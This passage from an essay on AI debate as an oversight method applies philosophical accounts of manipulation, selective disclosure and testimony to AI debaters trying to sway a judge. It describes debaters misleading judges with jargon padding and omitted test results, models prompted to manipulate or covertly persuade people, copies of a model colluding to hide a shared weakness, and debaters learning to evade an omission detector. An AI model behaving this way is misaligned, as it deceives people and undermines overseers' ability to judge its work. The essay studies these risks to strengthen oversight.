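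Other philosophers hold that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, even if the influence is not. This condition hardly applies to AI debate, because the judge knows that each debater's speeches are meant to persuade her to accept its answer. However, she may not know which parts of a speech are changing her mind.

### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

In 1996, Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The ideals are the manipulator's own, so people who spread a groundless fear that they sincerely share are not manipulating anyone. Claudia Mills gave a similar definition, in which manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad, disguised as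 good ones. In Anne Barnhill's version, falling short in this way is also typically or probably against the target's own interest.

These accounts fit Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion, but they fit pressure less well. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a husband who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. He wants her to eat, but he need not be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

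Accounts based on pressure start from cases like one described by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it only to stay on good terms with him. This is not persuasion, because the patient is not convinced, or coercion, because refusing would have been awkward but possible. But Iago can deceive Othello without pressuring him, and most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the two forms by defining manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Such a definition covers more cases, but leaves open what deception and pressure have in common.

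Noggle argues in a 2025 book that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make a mistake. Tricks lead people to adopt a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement, like a tired parent who buys an ice cream after deciding not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether manipulative pressure always works this way. Faden's patient, for example, may have sensibly decided to take a pill for the sake of a good relationship with the doctor.

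In a debate, pressure may affect what the judge reports more than what she believes. If a debater writes "No competent judge could disagree", the judge might raise her stated probability to avoid looking foolish, even though she is no more confident.

### Good reasons and careless speakers

Mills observed that manipulators value reasons for their effects, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin replies that manipulators can therefore use good reasons too. He imagines a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are most popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin thinks she has acted manipulatively because she chose those policies only to get elected, even if they are the right ones and people vote for her because of them.

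In later work, Gorin described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Roughly, a speaker's influence tracks reasons if it would change if the reasons changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are several kinds of reason, including those that objectively support a choice and those based on the person's own beliefs. This is less of a problem in an AI debate, since the judge only has to decide which answer is right and the reasons that matter are evidence.

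Klenk argues that manipulation is a kind of negligence: manipulators do not choose their method because it reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support because they recognize those reasons. This can happen through emotion as well as argument. To avoid manipulating someone, a speaker must satisfy two conditions:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the hearer, the speaker would have chosen a different one.
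2. The method that the speaker chooses does reveal reasons to the hearer.

The husband and the cafeteria manager both fail the first condition, because they chose whatever would work. A politician in one of Klenk's examples fails it too. She gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it herself. People can also be negligent without realizing it, so the account allows for unintentional manipulation. Its drawback is its breadth. Klenk accepts that lovers often manipulate each other, but holds that this need not be wrong. On this account, a barrister who presents a sound defence only because it will win the case would also be manipulating the jury.

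After so many counterexamples, some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. In *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, Cohen (2025) observes that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it and argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people see an influence as manipulation when it resembles operating a machine. The resemblance is stronger if, for example, the influence exploits a psychological weakness, is not transparent, has effects the person does not want or differs from what people would expect in the situation.

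This view can accommodate all the cases above, but it sets no boundary between manipulation and other influence, and an overseer who wants to penalize manipulation needs one. Barnhill suggests a practical alternative, which is to identify the feature of the influence that people object to and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. The technical padding, for example, raises the judge's confidence without adding evidence, and an overseer can object to that without deciding whether to call it manipulation.

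### The same speech, different verdicts

The accounts give different answers about the padding and the vivid warning.

| Account | Is the technical padding manipulation? | Is the vivid warning manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only if every non-rational influence counts | Only if every non-rational influence counts |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the defender meant to exploit her respect for jargon and she could not easily have noticed | Probably not, because she can easily see that it appeals to her feelings |
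| Trickery | Yes, if the defender knows that the jargon is no evidence | No, if the opponent thinks that her alarm suits the risk |
| Pressure | No, unless it makes her feel foolish for disagreeing | No, unless it threatens her with blame |
| Mistake | Yes, because she becomes more confident than the evidence allows | No, because she ends at the right figure |
| Failure to track reasons | Yes, if the defender would write the same about an unsafe patch | No, if the opponent would drop the story once the test passed |
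| Negligence | Yes, because it reveals no reasons | No, if the opponent chose it to make her notice the failed test |
| No definition | It has several of the typical features | It has few of them |

The vivid warning corrects the judge's earlier carelessness. If every non-rational influence is manipulation, the opponent has manipulated her into believing what the evidence supports. The mistake account does not count the warning as manipulation, because it helped her avoid a mistake.

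Suppose the story had instead brought the judge down to 5%. The story shows how bad a failure would be but gives no evidence of how likely one is. If she lowers her probability because the outcome is frightening, she confuses severity with likelihood, even though her fear may be proportionate to the danger. She does not have to account for severity in her probability, because an overseer can do so by requiring more confidence before installing the patch, such as the 90% in the earlier example.

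People's intuitions about appeals to fear also vary. A television advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, implying that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a classic case of manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. By his 1996 definition, it was manipulative if its makers thought the fear was exaggerated.

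Whether the padding counts as manipulation can also depend on what the speaker believes. If the defender sincerely takes its jargon to be evidence, it has not tricked the judge in Mills's sense or Noggle's, even though the judge's 80% is just as unfounded.

### When the speaker is an AI

Philosophers doubted that manipulation requires intent before AI systems raised the question. Small children can behave manipulatively before they can form complicated plans. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, plausibly to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for a manipulator to aim at getting their way and be reckless about how they do it.

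The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whatever makes people stay longer. The resulting site could have features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Training a debater on verdicts can likewise produce padding, whether or not the model has anything like a plan to mislead. To apply Mills's definition, an overseer would have to find out whether the model knew that its argument was bad. The model's private reasoning might not mention this, and philosophers disagree about what it would mean for a language model to know it.

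Whether the defender planned to overwhelm the judge or merely learned to write that way, she has no better reason to think the patch safe. This holds even if one says that a system that merely learned to write that way cannot manipulate, or does so only in a looser sense, or if one blames its designer for taking too little care. Intent matters for other purposes, such as predicting whether the model would deceive people elsewhere.

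Klenk's account requires less knowledge of the speaker's mind. The overseer knows before the debate begins that a reward that depends only on the verdict does not favour speeches that reveal reasons. But this is true even when a debater happens to give excellent evidence, so it is a better objection to the training than to any particular speech.

To compare debaters, the overseer could test the first condition directly. For example, they could find a judge who responds more to padding than to test results, tell the debater so, and see which it uses. Klenk suggests assessing manipulation with causal models of a speaker's choices, but leaves building them to future work.

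Gorin's definition requires intent, since the influence must deliberately fail to track reasons. An overseer can drop that requirement and measure the rest. Suppose a debater defends 50 safe patches and 50 unsafe ones, and judges end up about 80% confident that the patches are safe in both groups. Its speeches then don't help judges tell safe patches from unsafe ones, whatever it intended. If judges end up 80% confident for the safe patches and 30% for the unsafe ones, its influence tracks the evidence at least partly. This test requires patches whose safety the overseer already knows, and it describes the debater's speeches in general, not any one of them. A poor result could also arise because judges ignored good evidence.

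### Attempted and successful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measure how often a model attempts manipulation separately from how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Their definition of manipulation as deliberately bypassing reason also covers trickery, since it includes misrepresenting information. To count attempts, they look for eight cues in the model's messages:

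- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Nine studies in the UK, the US and India tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. A third of them read one-sided information cards. The others talked for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative cues with half of these people. For the other half, they instructed it not to deceive anyone and did not mention cues. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by donating part of a bonus to what they believed was a real campaign group.

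In the conversations about policy, an AI judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of the responses when the instructions asked for cues and in 8.8% when they did not. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two sets of instructions in how often people strengthened or reversed their views. Both changed more minds than the cards did. For investments, asking for cues led more people to strengthen their existing view, but not more to reverse it. For health, it led more people to reverse their view.

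People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it made them doubt their environment or maligned others. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The experiment does not show how often manipulation succeeded, because its measure of success includes every change of mind, whether the person was persuaded by an accurate fact or gave in to false urgency. To measure the manipulation's effect, an overseer would have to compare otherwise similar messages with and without it.

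The eight cues could also mislead an overseer who used them to supervise debates. A detector would probably flag the vivid warning as an appeal to fear, but would miss the technical padding, which matches none of the cues. Most of the accounts above count the padding as manipulation, but not the warning. An overseer could add padding to the list, but a debater in training may find tactics that nobody thought to list.

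### Covert and open persuasion

Many philosophers believe that hiding an influence makes it more effective. If so, covert persuasion ought to be especially worrying. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert with open persuasion in a field experiment. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters used for ordinary tasks over twelve weeks. For the last eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

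Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal of $1,500 a month, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

People in the covert group heard far less of the argument, so this result does not show that hiding an argument's purpose weakens it. For four in ten of them, basic income never came up. When it did, the sentences naming it amounted to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. After adjusting for the people whom the covert arguments never reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. The persuasion was also not perfectly hidden, since people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing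 to keep using it.

A debate judge is in much the same position as the people in the open conversation, because she reads a sustained argument and knows that someone is trying to persuade her. Those people changed their minds despite knowing this. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income against it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22, so we can't tell from its success which side was right. It was not necessarily manipulative, since there are reasonable arguments on both sides of a political question.

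*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, and traced the advantage to how quickly the systems supplied large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Supplying information is rational persuasion if it is accurate and the hearer can assess it. But a judge who receives claims faster than she can check them may be little better off than one who reads padding. Word limits like those Khan and colleagues imposed reduce the problem without requiring anyone to decide which claims are manipulative.

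### What an overseer would have to observe

Each account requires an overseer to look for something different.

| Account | What the overseer would have to observe | How they might observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Whether the judge weighed what she read or reacted without thinking about it | Her notes or written reasoning, which may be incomplete |
| Hidden influence | What the debater tried to hide, and whether the judge could easily have noticed it | The debater's instructions and private reasoning, and questions to the judge |
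| Trickery | What the debater took to be good evidence or a suitable emotion, and what it wanted her to believe or feel | The debater's private reasoning, or its answers when it has nothing to gain |
| Pressure | Whether the speech attaches a cost to disagreeing | The transcript |
| Mistake | Whether the judge's final confidence is wrong, and whether the debater's influence worked by making it wrong | An independent assessment of the evidence |
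| Failure to track reasons | Whether the debater's influence changes when the evidence does | Many debates on questions with known answers |
| Negligence | Whether the debater would have used a method that revealed no reasons | The reward, and tests in which such a method works better |
| No definition | How many typical features the speech has, and how strongly | A combination of the sources above |

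Pressure is the easiest to check, because a threat or an insult has to appear in the speech to have any effect. But few of the ways a debater can mislead a judge involve pressure, and the technical padding does not. To apply the mistake account, the overseer must know how much confidence the evidence supports, which on a hard question takes about as much work as judging the debate.

The accounts based on negligence and on tracking reasons let the overseer do most of the checking in advance, by studying how the debater was trained and how it behaves on questions with known answers. The results help with a new debate only if the debater behaves the same way when nobody knows the answer. They are also better evidence about the debater than about the speech in front of the judge, since a debater can pad one speech even if it usually follows the evidence, or be right about this patch even if it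 usually pads.

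## Selective disclosure: how true statements can mislead

A debater can mislead a judge without jargon, pressure or false statements. Suppose the patch's defender ran four tests and reports only the three that passed. As in an earlier example, 95% of safe patches and 60% of unsafe ones pass each test, and the results are independent. Three passes justify raising the judge's confidence from 50% to 80%. But the fourth test failed, which happens with 5% of safe patches and 40% of unsafe ones, so all four results justify only 33%. The judge reasoned correctly from true and relevant statements, but she now thinks the patch is probably safe when the full results show that it probably isn't.

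### Rational manipulation

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers whether leaving out evidence can be wrong even when the speaker sincerely believes the conclusion. In his example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her pro-choice position. She thinks the facts are true but would lead him to the wrong conclusion, so she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

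1. The speaker aims to persuade the hearer of a claim.
2. The speaker believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. The speaker knows some true information that the hearer might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. The speaker deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the hearer.
5. The hearer has no compelling reason to expect this.

The patch's defender would meet the first four conditions if it believed that the patch was safe and that the fourth test had failed only because of a faulty machine. A debater that knows the patch is unsafe fails the second condition, because it is leading the judge to a conclusion it knows is false. The conditions also allow a speaker with little space to concentrate on what it considers the best evidence, though this excuse weakens as the discussion gets longer. A speaker that tries to hide the failure by mentioning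 it only where the judge is unlikely to notice it is still suppressing it.

Breakey argues that rational manipulation is wrong because it disrespects the hearer's autonomy in three ways. First, it lacks his consent. Bob presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and he has not agreed to let Anna choose it for him. Second, it disrespects his epistemic autonomy, his standing as someone who can reason. Anna works around Bob's supposed mistake instead of discussing it, so he can't correct it, and she can't find out if the mistake was hers. Bob's belief is also fragile, because he may abandon it when he later learns the facts Anna left out. Third, it disrespects his personal autonomy, his right to run his own life. Anna is not entitled to make up Bob's mind for him, even if she reasons better than he does.

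Breakey also applies what he calls a sunlight test. A tactic fails this test if it works only when the hearer doesn't know about it and hasn't agreed to it. Anna could hardly expect to persuade Bob if she told him that she was leaving out some facts because he would misunderstand them. The defender would have the same difficulty if it had to announce that it was keeping quiet about a fourth test.

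### When the judge expects omissions

The fifth condition matters most for AI debate, because the judge knows that each debater is defending one answer. Breakey thinks it is hard to accuse a speaker of manipulation when people know the speaker will suppress evidence, since they can look elsewhere or decline to listen. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers know that salespeople emphasize the advantages of what they sell. By his definition, a debater that leaves out the failed test is not rationally manipulating the judge. But he adds that making an argument that fails to meet one of the five conditions may still be wrong, perhaps for the same reasons that manipulation is.

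Knowing that the debater is partisan seems to excuse the debater more than it supports the judge's belief. She can't complain that it hid its role, but if she ends at 80%, her confidence is still far above what the four tests justify. To correct for the omission, she has to know what the debater could have shown her. If she knows that it ran four tests and would have reported every pass, she can infer that the fourth failed and lower her confidence to 33%. If she knows that it ran twenty tests and had room to report only three passes, she should stay at about 50%, because nearly every unsafe patch passes at least three tests out of twenty. A judge who knows only that debaters are partisan can't tell which correction to make.

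Expectations are less clear in other settings. Breakey mentions a doctor who recommends a treatment and a friend who sells cars, each of whom has a reason to persuade and a reason to be frank. An AI critic that was rewarded in training for finding flaws is in a similar position if reviewers take it for a neutral assistant. Zhang and colleagues note that when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, the exchange has the structure of a consultancy. People using an AI assistant presumably expect help rather than advocacy, so they are more likely than a debate judge to meet Breakey's fifth condition.

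### Withholding evidence for the judge's benefit

Courts sometimes withhold true evidence from jurors. For example, they restrict evidence of a defendant's past misconduct because jurors might give it too much weight. Alvin Goldman defended some practices of this kind, which he called epistemic paternalism, in a 1991 paper. As Breakey describes it, someone who controls information substitutes their own judgment for the audience's to improve the audience's beliefs.

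A perfectly rational judge never expects to do worse by seeing more evidence if seeing it takes no time or effort, so the case for withholding evidence depends on the judge being someone who would weigh it badly. Suppose a faulty machine almost certainly caused the failure, so that learning of the failure should lower the judge's confidence only from 80% to 79%. If the word "failed" would alarm her into dropping to 40%, she ends up closer to 79% by not hearing about the failure and staying at 80%.

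Breakey replies that a speaker needs to be extremely confident that the hearer will be better off, and that people tend to overrate their own judgment. A hearer who finds out is also likely to trust the speaker less in future. For these reasons among others, Breakey rejects the philosopher Stephen John's view that it is acceptable for climate scientists to hide some normal scientific practices that the public would misinterpret.

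A debater has a weaker case for withholding evidence than a court does. The debater's reward depends on the verdict, so it gains from an omission that persuades the judge, even if the omission doesn't make the judge more accurate. The debater could also mention the failed test and explain about the machine. O'Keefe found that refuting an objection tends to persuade slightly better than ignoring it, so a debater with a good explanation has little need to hide the failure.

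The overseer's position is more like the court's. A word limit also keeps evidence from the judge, but the overseer can announce the limit and explain it. Breakey accepts that some decision-makers, such as jurors and the scientists who assess drug safety, mainly want to get the answer right and would agree to restrictions that help them do so. The same is probably true of a debate judge. Epistemic paternalism can also mean requiring people to speak frankly, so an overseer who forces debaters to disclose evidence is practising it.

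### Steering a perfectly rational judge

A debater can steer a judge even if she knows exactly what the debater wants, hears the full result of every test and makes no mistakes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to run. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

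The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if a test always reveals the truth. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get this result. Each of them is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

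The figure of 3 in 7 comes from Bayes' rule. If f is the share of innocent defendants who get the result "guilty", the probability that someone with this result is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f).

This equals 50% when f is 3/7. If f were any higher, the judge would acquit everyone. Bayes' rule also requires her probabilities after the test to average 30%, her starting probability. They do, because she ends at 50% for 60 defendants and at zero for the other 40. In general, if she starts at probability p and convicts at a higher threshold t, the prosecutor can get convictions in p/t of cases.

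This investigation does not benefit the judge, who reaches the right verdict on 70 of the 100 defendants with or without it. It only changes her 30 errors from acquitting guilty people to convicting innocent ones.

A debater that chose its own tests could do the same to an overseer. Suppose half of all patches are safe, and the overseer installs a patch only when it is at least 90% likely to be safe, because an unsafe patch does nine times as much harm as a safe one does good. Every safe patch passes the defender's best test, and so does one in nine unsafe patches. Given 90 safe and 90 unsafe patches, the overseer installs all the safe ones and 10 unsafe ones. The harm from the 10 cancels the good from the 90, so the overseer would do equally well installing nothing.

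The prosecutor can influence the judge only if he can commit to a test and its result. According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), if he could only make unsupported claims, the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. Verified results give her a reason to listen, but a debater that chooses which results to produce can still mislead her.

### When an opponent repairs the omission

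Five years later, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, added a defence lawyer who wants acquittals and can also run any test. In the only equilibrium they find, the judge learns the truth about every defendant.

For example, the prosecutor's test reports 60 defendants as guilty, of whom 30 really are. The defence lawyer could add a test that proves the guilt of one of them. Only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, which is slightly under half, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor would then gain from a test that clears two innocent defendants. That leaves 57 defendants, of whom 29 are guilty, which is slightly over half, so the judge convicts all 57. One side can always gain by revealing more, until there is nothing left to reveal. In the model, the lawyers choose their tests at the same time, but if those tests left the judge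 uncertain, one lawyer would have a reason to choose a different test.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave similar conditions in 1986 for parties who already have the evidence. In their model, a naive judge who simply chooses among the decisions the parties propose still reaches the right one if the parties have the same information, both can prove the truth with verifiable evidence, and one party prefers the decision the judge would make if she knew everything. In a debate between two answers, the last condition always holds because one debater defends the right answer, but the first two may not hold.

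If the judge can't verify the evidence, a debater can lie about it instead of leaving something out. Vaccari (2023) observes that a decision-maker can rely on interested parties when misreporting would hurt them much more than it helps, but that often it wouldn't. Suppose the defender claims that the fourth test passed, the opponent claims that it failed, and the judge can't run it. The opponent has drawn the judge's attention to the test, but the judge still doesn't know who is right.

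If the debaters have different information, the opponent may never learn about the fourth test. Giving both debaters the same test log solves this, as long as the opponent reads it and recognizes which results matter.

The debaters' interests also have to conflict. Gentzkow and Kamenica consider a trial that turns on whether the CIA obtained a confession legally or through torture. Both lawyers would prefer that terrorist organizations not learn the answer, since it would help those organizations train their members. If both lawyers care about this moderately, they can settle on revealing so little that the judge's belief ends at either 25% or 75%. Two copies of an AI model could likewise both avoid mentioning a weakness they share, if training had given them a common reason to hide it.

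Debaters with strictly opposed interests still have no reason to look for new evidence if each one's reward rises in direct proportion to the judge's probability for its answer. Suppose a test would move a judge who starts at 50% to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. Each debater's average reward is the same with or without the test, so neither has a reason to run it. Under the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used, both would rather avoid the test, because it would lower their average scores from −1 to −1.32. This reasoning applies only while the debaters don't know the result. A debater that already knows the test favours its side gains by reporting it. An all-or-nothing reward, like the lawyers' interest in the verdict, gives debaters a stronger reason to look for new evidence.

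Finally, Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the judge can process any amount of information without effort, so neither side can bury the other's evidence under useless material. Real judges have limited time. *Competition in Persuasion* (2021) reports a laboratory game designed to test the theory. Two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did, and receivers earned more as a result, but even in this setting competition did not lead to the full disclosure that the theory predicts.

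### What a critic added on code, logic and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic problems to compare their proposer-and-critic debates with consultancies in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so the proposer could fail to mention a flaw but could not hide it. Nobody assigned the proposer a wrong answer to defend, which makes the comparison fairer to consultancy.

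They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table's last column gives the share of correct verdicts where the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain from debate over consultancy | Own checking, consultancy and debate |
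|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, possibly chance | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, possibly chance | 67% and 53% |

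With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. For the three pairs that benefited, debate lowered judges' acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while their rejection rate for correct solutions stayed about the same. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a programming problem in which a critic helped the judge. The program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s, where a node's subtree includes the node and everything below it. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program compared s only with n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the supplied examples and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge learned the correct minimum and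 tried a case with n = 3 and s = 3. No such tree exists, because the smallest sum for three nodes is 5, and the judge rejected the program. The critic had no secret evidence but directed the judge to a case that the proposer's defence had ignored.

In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. In one of these debates, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, citing a special case for zero that did not exist in the code. Because there were only five pairs and both problems occurred in the same two, the experiment can't show which problem matters more.

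In trial debates about the final answers to mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could therefore point out a real mistake in the reasoning and lead the judge to reject a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest having judges assess individual steps against a marking scheme instead. In 2026 work on training with mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues found that pointing out mistakes seemed much easier to learn than convincing a judge of the true solution when the opponent had given a flawed one. A critic that has learned only to find mistakes may leave the judge knowing that a proof is wrong but not what the right answer is.

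Some judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compared debate with a protocol in which two models work through their disagreement together. For one pair of models, collaboration beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two skilled opponents, though the stronger judges apparently learned something from the debate.

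### Checking for omissions

An overseer could require debaters to disclose evidence against their own answers. This is easiest to check if the overseer fixes a list of tests in advance and requires every result. A program can then compare the list with the defender's report and find the missing fourth test almost every time. But the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example would satisfy this rule, because he reports everything and steers the judge through his choice of test. To prevent this, the overseer also has to control which tests go on the list, for example by letting the opponent choose half of them.

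A duty to disclose everything the judge would consider relevant is much harder to check, because the overseer would have to know what the debater knows. A debater could also comply by attaching a 4,000-line log with the failure somewhere in the middle, which is a version of Breakey's small print. If the duty covers only what the debater already knows, the debater has a reason not to run tests that might fail.

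The overseer could instead have a separate model search the sources for evidence that the debaters left out. This is practical when the sources are limited, like a test log or a short story. To estimate the error rate, the overseer could delete known results from complete reports and count how many the search recovers. Suppose it recovers 90% of them and never raises a false alarm. If half of all reports omit something important, finding nothing lowers the chance of an omission from 50% to 9%. However, a debater trained against the search may hide evidence better than the overseer did in the test. The search also can't find evidence that nobody recorded, such as crashes that users never reported.

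The search will also find many omissions that don't matter, since a speech with three quotations leaves out nearly all of its source. To find the ones that matter, the overseer could turn Breakey's sunlight test into a measurement. After the judge states her probability, the overseer shows her what the debater left out and records how far her probability moves. In the opening example, learning about the failed test would move it from 80% to 33%. The overseer can measure this without knowing why the debater left something out.

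A large shift shows that the judge considers the evidence important, but she may be wrong about that. The omission did almost no harm to the judge who drops to 40% over a test that failed because of a faulty machine. To tell whether an omission mattered, the overseer has to find out why the test failed, which takes some work but usually less than deciding from scratch whether the patch is safe.

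## Testimony: when a judge may take a debater's word

Suppose the patch's defender admits that the fourth test failed and blames a faulty machine. The judge can't examine the machine, so she has to decide whether to believe the explanation just because the defender wrote it. Philosophers call it testimony when someone reports something for others to believe. People depend on testimony for most of what they know about history, medicine and one another, and often they couldn't follow the reasoning behind it even if they saw it.

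A judge can legitimately change her mind without following an argument for the new belief. If an engineer she has good reason to trust inspected a machine and found a fault, she may believe him without understanding the inspection. But she needs some reason to trust a speaker, and a debater assigned to one side gives her very little.

### Depending on people who know more

John Hardwig defended this kind of dependence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He observed that he believed many things without having the evidence himself. According to *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007), Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs, but the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to do so for all of them. He held that a layperson can gain knowledge from an expert without having the expert's reasons, and he called the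 layperson's trust at least partly blind.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks the word "blind" is too strong. A layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think they are good. For example, she may know that the engineer has diagnosed dozens of machines correctly. A judge could accept the thousand-step proof on similar grounds if she had reason to think the debater believed it because of good evidence. But if a coin toss assigned the debater to defend the patch, it would have argued for the patch whatever evidence it had.

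### What theories of testimony require

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these must ultimately come from something other than testimony, such as the hearer's own observations. Elizabeth Fricker defends a modest version in *Against Gullibility* (1994). The hearer must show that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, but not that people in general tell the truth. Fricker counts a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if they are sincere in making it and competent, meaning that if they sincerely said it, it would be true.

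She allows listeners to assume that a speaker is sincere, as long as they stay alert for signs of lying, and competent on everyday matters, such as what the speaker had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, listeners need to know something about the speaker's abilities. The judge can't make either assumption about a debater with an assigned side, because she knows it would defend the patch whatever it believed, and memory handling is not an everyday matter. She might learn from the model's results on programming tests that it is competent, but a competent debater that isn't sincere may be better at misleading her.

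Fricker also thinks that people often detect insincerity from a speaker's manner, without being able to say how. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) replies that, according to research on lie detection, monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Some psychologists disagree, but a judge reading a transcript has less to go on anyway, since she can't hear a tone of voice.

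Non-reductionists hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. Against reductionism, C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody has time to confirm enough reports about history, biology and so on to establish that testimony is generally reliable. Fricker's version of reductionism avoids this objection, but critics say it still can't explain how a three-year-old learns from her parents, or why a traveller may believe a stranger's directions to a hotel. Tyler Burge applies the non-reductionist right to any statement that a hearer understands and that someone presents as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a counterexample in which aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, reporting that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the report,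 but believing it seems foolish.

A debate judge has reason to doubt what she hears from the start, because she knows that one debater is defending a wrong answer. Goldman adds that a default right to believe each of two experts does not help when they contradict each other, since nobody can reasonably believe both.

On the assurance view, the hearer's reason for belief comes from her relationship with the speaker. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it in their presence. A friend who tells you that a shop is open invites you to trust him and takes responsibility for your belief. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. A fingerprint is evidence even if nobody meant to leave it, but an assurance has to be given intentionally. The Stanford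 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* mentions a related argument that a hearer can also gain a right to complain if the statement turns out to be false.

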